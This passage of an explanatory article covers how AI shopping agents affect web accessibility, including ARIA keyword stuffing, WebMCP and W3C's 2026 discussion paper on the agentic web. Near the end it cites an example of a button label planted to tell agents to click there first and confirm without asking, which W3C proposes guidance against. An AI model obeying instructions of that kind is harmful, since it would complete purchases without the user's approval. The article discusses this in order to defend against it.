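A shop that aimed only for the agent score could therefore ignore low contrast, the most common fault in WebAIM's scan. Even the checks that count toward the score can't detect a wrong label. Cerovac gives the example of a manual whose picture shows "110VAC" while its description gives "230VAC". The description passes the automatic check, but following it could destroy the appliance.

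Some owners may also write labels to attract agents. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, expects marketers to fill ARIA with search terms, as they have done with image descriptions for decades. A button that should be called "Place order" might become "Place order cheap fresh organic grocery delivery". Blind customers would hear the extra words every time, though sighted customers would not see them. Voice-control software might also no longer recognise the button when a user said "click Place order".

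The larger risk is that shops let agents bypass the page. With WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, a website can offer agents a list of actions such as "add to basket", so that they don't have to find the buttons. This could make agents much more reliable for disabled users, but it could also let a shop serve agents well while its checkout stays unusable for someone who wants to do their own shopping. Watson, who chairs W3C's board, has asked why anyone would bother with a retail website once agents can shop. Osman says voice shopping with an agent is almost the only way she has been able to buy clothes independently, and she wants to keep that benefit without letting the human interface "rot". Cloud Four recommends that developers first fix gaps in the page's ordinary code, which helps both agents and assistive technology.

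Commercial pressure to serve AI agents may not lead shops to fix the pages where disabled customers get stuck. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 79% of the agent visits HUMAN Security measured were to product and search pages, and only 2.3% were to checkout and payment pages. These figures come from one security company's customers, but if they are typical, a shop has much more reason to improve its product listings for agents than to repair its payment form.

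#### W3C's discussion paper

Le Hegaret, who leads W3C's technical strategy, finished the paper on 20 October 2026 to prepare for the organisation's annual meeting. It is a non-binding staff proposal. He wants to keep people at the centre of the web "while allowing AI agents to act on their behalf", and proposes nine principles. The seventh is "Accessibility for people comes first", according to Accessibility.build's *W3C’s Plan for the Agentic Web Puts Accessibility First on Paper* (2026). Under this principle, developers should not repurpose labels or image descriptions for machines at people's expense. Another principle is that channels for AI should not replace the web people use.

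The most concrete proposal is for W3C's ARIA group to write guidance against putting instructions to agents in labels. Cornelißen (2026), in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web*, gives the example of a label that tells agents to click there first and confirm without asking. Le Hegaret also asks each W3C group whose technology is used by agents to list what agents need to work reliably and, separately, what people need to stay safe and in control. People's needs take priority where the two lists conflict.

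On consent, the paper calls for real approval before consequential actions, a way to see and undo what an agent did, and permissions that users can revoke. For payments, it adds spending limits and clear receipts. It also warns against asking for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, as Cornelißen reports. Accessibility.build approves of the principle and the guidance on labels, but objects that the proposals on consent, handover, forms and payments were written without disabled people in mind.

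The objection is fair, as the handover of steps from agent to user shows. Le Hegaret considers it a strength of the browser that people can step in. A blind customer who delegated the checkout because its buttons have no labels can't take over there. The switch user can, but the delivery slot may expire while she does. The proposed lists could cover both cases by requiring agents to hand over only steps that the user can operate, and to allow enough time for them.

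*Reflections from TPAC 2026* (de Vries, 2026) reports broad agreement at W3C's annual meeting to set up a working group on agents. The group's draft charter lists W3C's accessibility groups as partners, and they could raise these cases there. Shops and agent makers could still ignore the resulting standards unless a regulator adopted them, as the Justice Department did with WCAG.
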